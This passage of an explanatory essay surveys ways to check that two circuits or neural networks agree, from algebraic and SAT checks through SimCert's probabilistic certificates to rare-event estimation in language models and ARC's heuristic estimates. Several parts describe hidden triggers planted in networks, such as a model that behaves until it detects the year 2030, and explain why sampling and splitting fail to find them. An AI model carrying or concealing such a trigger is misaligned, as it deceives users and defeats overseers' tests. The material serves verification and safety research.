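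The method depends on the rule against testing a variable twice on the same path. Without that rule, the polynomial could contain x², which equals x for bits but not for other numbers. Two equivalent diagrams could then have different polynomials, and the checker would report a difference that doesn't exist. Ordinary logic circuits have the same problem, because translating each AND gate into a product turns x AND x into x². The algebraic multiplier checkers replace x² with x, but this requires working with the expanded polynomial, which may be enormous.

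### Nothing spreads a network's errors

A polynomial in one variable that is 0 on a whole interval is 0 everywhere. A ReLU is 0 for every negative number and then starts to rise, so a ReLU network can differ from another in one small place and match it exactly everywhere else. For example, let

T(x) = ReLU(x₁ + … + x₆₄ − 63),

with every input between 0 and 1. T reaches 1 when all the inputs are 1, but it is nonzero only in a corner that fills 1/64!, or about 10^−89, of the box. If somebody adds T to one of a network's outputs, random testing will essentially never reveal it.

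Many differences between trained networks are spread widely, and sampling finds those easily. But nothing in training guarantees that all of them are.

The lemma would apply to networks that are polynomials, as long as the arithmetic was exact. For example, if each neuron squared its input instead of applying a ReLU, a ten-layer network would have degree at most 2^10 = 1,024. But we could only use the lemma to test whether two networks are strictly equivalent, and separately trained networks almost never are. It would not bound how large their differences are or how often a large one occurs.

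### Hardware that is wrong on purpose

Chip designers sometimes accept small errors too, because a slightly wrong adder or multiplier can be smaller and use less energy. This may be a good trade in image processing. Two common measures of such a circuit's quality are the worst-case error, which is the largest difference from the correct result on any input, and the error rate, which is the share of inputs with a wrong result.

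Error rate and worst-case error can rank designs in opposite orders. An 8-bit adder that drops the carry from its lower four bits to its upper four is wrong on 47% of input pairs (120 of every 256), but always by exactly 16. A second adder is wrong on only one of the 65,536 input pairs (0.0015%), but it flips the highest of its nine output bits there, an error of 256. The second is clearly better for adjusting the brightness of a photo. The first may be safer if somebody can choose the inputs and gains from a large error.

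A SAT solver can prove a limit on the worst-case error. The checker builds a miter that subtracts one circuit's result from the other's and outputs 1 if the difference exceeds a limit T. If the formula stating that the miter outputs 1 is unsatisfiable, the error is at most T on every input. This is ε-equivalence for hardware.

Finding the error rate requires counting the inputs on which an ordinary miter outputs 1. This is easy with a BDD, where each node has a share, the fraction of inputs that lead from it to the end point 1. The end points have shares 0 and 1, and every other node's share is the average of its two branches' shares. For the carry bit and the wrong guess h, the node that tests c has a share of 1/2, the node above it 1/4 and the top node 1/8, so the error rate for uniformly random inputs is exactly 1/8. If the diagram is too big to build, the checker needs another way to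 count, and counting is at least as hard as proving equivalence, because a count of 0 is a proof of equivalence.

### A guarantee for most of a box

*SimCert* proves a similar statement about a network and its compressed copy. Given a tolerance ε and a share γ, it tries to show that the two outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the inputs in a box. The paper argues that a pass-or-fail proof is often too strict, because it treats a copy that deviates on 0.5% of inputs the same as one that deviates on 10%.

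The paper's "confidence level" γ is a share of inputs, unlike the 95% confidence of a random test. The method draws no samples. Like other differential verifiers, it first computes linear functions that bound the difference from above and below. It then assumes that the input variables vary independently within the box. A linear function of many independent variables usually stays near its average, since the variables rarely all raise it or all lower it at once.

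Bernstein's inequality makes this precise. Let Z be the linear upper bound, μ its average, σ² its variance and M the furthest it can get from μ. Then

Pr[Z ≥ μ + t] ≤ exp(−t²/(2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

Setting t = ε − μ bounds the share of the box where the difference could exceed ε, and the lower bound works the same way. An earlier framework, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each input and not the variance. Compression usually changes the output by similar amounts across the box, so the variance is small and Bernstein's inequality tends to give a tighter bound.

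Neither inequality is tight when there are few inputs. In an example from the paper, x is uniform on [−1, 1], and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within ±ε, with ε = 0.5, on at least 13.9% of the interval, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. The two lines alone guarantee about 78%, because the upper line never exceeds 0.43 and the lower line falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.556, which is 22% of the interval.

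The largest networks in the tests classify CIFAR-10 photographs and have five layers of 2,048 neurons. SimCert compared them with pruned copies while 30 randomly chosen pixels varied. With 5% of the network pruned and ε = 0.075, a worst-case method could certify changes of up to 0.31 per pixel. SimCert certified changes of up to 0.37 for 99.99% of the box of allowed inputs. Across four levels of pruning, dropping the guarantee for 0.01% of the inputs made the certified changes 9% to 20% larger. Because at least 30 input values vary, a box that is 20% wider has more than 200 times the volume.

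This is a real guarantee, but only for independent random noise around one image. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly related, so a guarantee for 99.99% of the box doesn't apply to 99.99% of the photographs a camera would take. It also doesn't identify which inputs are in the remaining 0.01%.

### Measuring the bad region

A verifier can also split the domain to measure the share of inputs that violate a property. For example, the network 0.999·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) differs from x by more than 0.0005 only where x is above 0.5. A verifier that cuts [−1, 1] at 0 and 0.5 can prove that the error stays within 0.0005 on the first two pieces and exceeds it throughout the last, which is exactly 25% of the domain.

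Cuts rarely separate good inputs from bad ones exactly, so some pieces usually remain undecided. The bad share is at least the volume of the pieces proved bad, and at most that volume plus that of the undecided pieces. Both limits are guaranteed, and further splitting brings them closer together. *SimCert* cites a branch-and-bound method by Boetius, Leue and Sutter that tightens probability bounds in this way. It also describes #DNN-Verification, the problem of counting a network's unsafe inputs. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues gave an exact counter for this problem and a probabilistic approximation called CountingProVe.

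Splitting the input space into boxes works best with few inputs. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, halving each pixel's range once produces 2^784 boxes.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Language models are too big for these guarantees, but people use them so much that even rare failures matter. With a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 3 × 10^−6 means 3,000 failures a day. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, and that later training only makes these improbable. Developers therefore need to estimate the probability of failures that may be too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

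In importance sampling, researchers alter the model or its inputs so that the failure becomes common, then draw samples. To correct for the alteration, they weight each sample by its original probability divided by its new probability. If the altered version never produces some kind of failure, the estimate omits that kind without warning.

Another approach is splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. Researchers need a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the event. They keep the best tenth of the samples, make small random changes to produce new ones that score at least as well, and repeat. If each stage has a probability of 1/10, nine stages reach an event with a probability of 10^−9, using thousands of samples instead of billions. Webb and colleagues applied this to image classifiers in 2019. Splitting doesn't work for a trigger that needs an exact password, because an input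 with 63 of the 64 bits right may score no higher than a random one.

The meaning of such an estimate depends on what the researchers treat as random. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) fixes the model's input and estimates how often the model's randomly chosen words produce the rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability that the model's internal activations fall in the region that leads to the event, and calls its method "diagnostic rather than defensive". Neither estimate comes with a guarantee, and a tiny probability for one prompt doesn't rule out a much larger one for another.

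### Estimating from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate the probability of rare failures without running the model. It uses heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. Such a finding can overturn a heuristic estimate, but not a proof. Suppose two wires in a logic circuit are each 1 on half of the inputs. A heuristic argument estimates that their AND is 1 on a quarter of the inputs. If somebody then notices that the two wires always have the same value, the estimate rises to a half.

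In exchange, heuristic arguments can handle noise. The shortest proofs about the transformer that finds the largest number gave vacuous bounds because they had to assume the worst about every small error, whereas a heuristic estimate can assume that most of these errors cancel out.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this on untrained MLPs (fully connected networks) with random weights. The task was to estimate a particular network's average output from its weights, given independent, normally distributed inputs.

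The method sends a description of the whole input distribution through the network. The program can calculate exactly how a layer of weights changes the averages and covariances of the values. The simplest version assumes that the value entering each ReLU follows a bell curve. If that curve has average 0 and standard deviation 1, for example, the ReLU's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. After the first ReLU, the values no longer quite follow bell curves, so more accurate versions also track higher cumulants, which are numbers that describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve, such as how lopsided it is.

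For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage shrinks with depth. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

The results for rare events are more relevant here. If an event has probability p, an estimate from N samples has an average squared error of about p/N, while always guessing 0 has a squared error of p², so guessing 0 is better than sampling once p is below 1/N. The researchers estimated how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeds 3, using about as much arithmetic as N = 5,695 samples would take. Their method's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about 2 × 10^−6. It still beat the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than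 1/N.

The paper also proves a theorem that bounds an estimator's squared error, averaged over random weights, for very wide networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs. Because the bound is on an average, it doesn't guarantee accuracy for any given network. Hardly any of these random networks would contain a planted trigger, so an estimator could miss every such trigger and still satisfy the bound.

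Trained networks are the main open problem. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), training can make specific departures from a bell curve important, and the current method doesn't track them. ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which departures to track and updating that advice at every training step. ARC compares the present result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the harder inductive step still to be done.

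The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures more broadly in *Competing with sampling* that estimates of this kind can always at least match random sampling, given suitable advice. But to be useful against a hidden trigger, an estimator has to do much better than sampling, as ARC's did for rare events in random networks. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a lock that opens on one combination. Guessing that a random combination never opens it requires no knowledge of the lock, yet the guess is almost exactly right on average. If one combination in 2^64 works, the squared error is only 2^−128.

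The work is far from complete. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC's researchers more or less fully understand some of the smallest, which have up to 32 parameters, but the larger ones remain unexplained. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, but considers the attempt worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

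### Which guarantee is enough?

Sampling is often enough for checking a compressed network. If a company wants a smaller network to sort customers' photos, and occasional mistakes do little harm, it can draw fresh photos from actual use, compare the two networks and calculate a limit on the disagreement rate. That limit is arguably more useful than a proof about small boxes around a few photos, because it covers the photos customers send. SimCert would also be useful if the company worried about sensor noise.

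If the inputs drift but no input becomes more than c times as likely as before, the disagreement rate can grow by at most a factor of c. With c = 100, a limit of 3 × 10^−6 becomes 3 × 10^−4. But no finite c works if the new inputs were impossible before. Suppose a model behaves well until it detects that the year is 2030. Tests on today's inputs would find no failures, and on 1 January 2030 the failure could go from almost impossible to certain. The company can sample again after the inputs change, but failures may already have happened by then.

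A low failure rate gives little protection against an adversary who chooses the inputs. The attacker needs only one bad input and can use the network's gradients to search for it, so an attack may lead straight to the 0.01% of the box that SimCert leaves out. A worst-case limit over every input the attacker can use, such as ε-equivalence or a robustness proof, helps more. Current verifiers can sometimes provide such a limit when the attacker can change only a few pixels by a small amount, but not when the attacker can type any text into a language model.

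Hidden triggers are harder still, because whoever planted one may have designed it so that neither gradients nor splitting help find it. An engineer with a recovered adder can rule out a trigger by proving that the adder matches the textbook function on every input. For diagrams that test each variable only once per path, a few random tests modulo a large prime are practically as good as such a proof. No current method can rule out a trigger in a large trained network, and a clean test on a million or even a trillion inputs is very weak evidence against a carefully hidden one.
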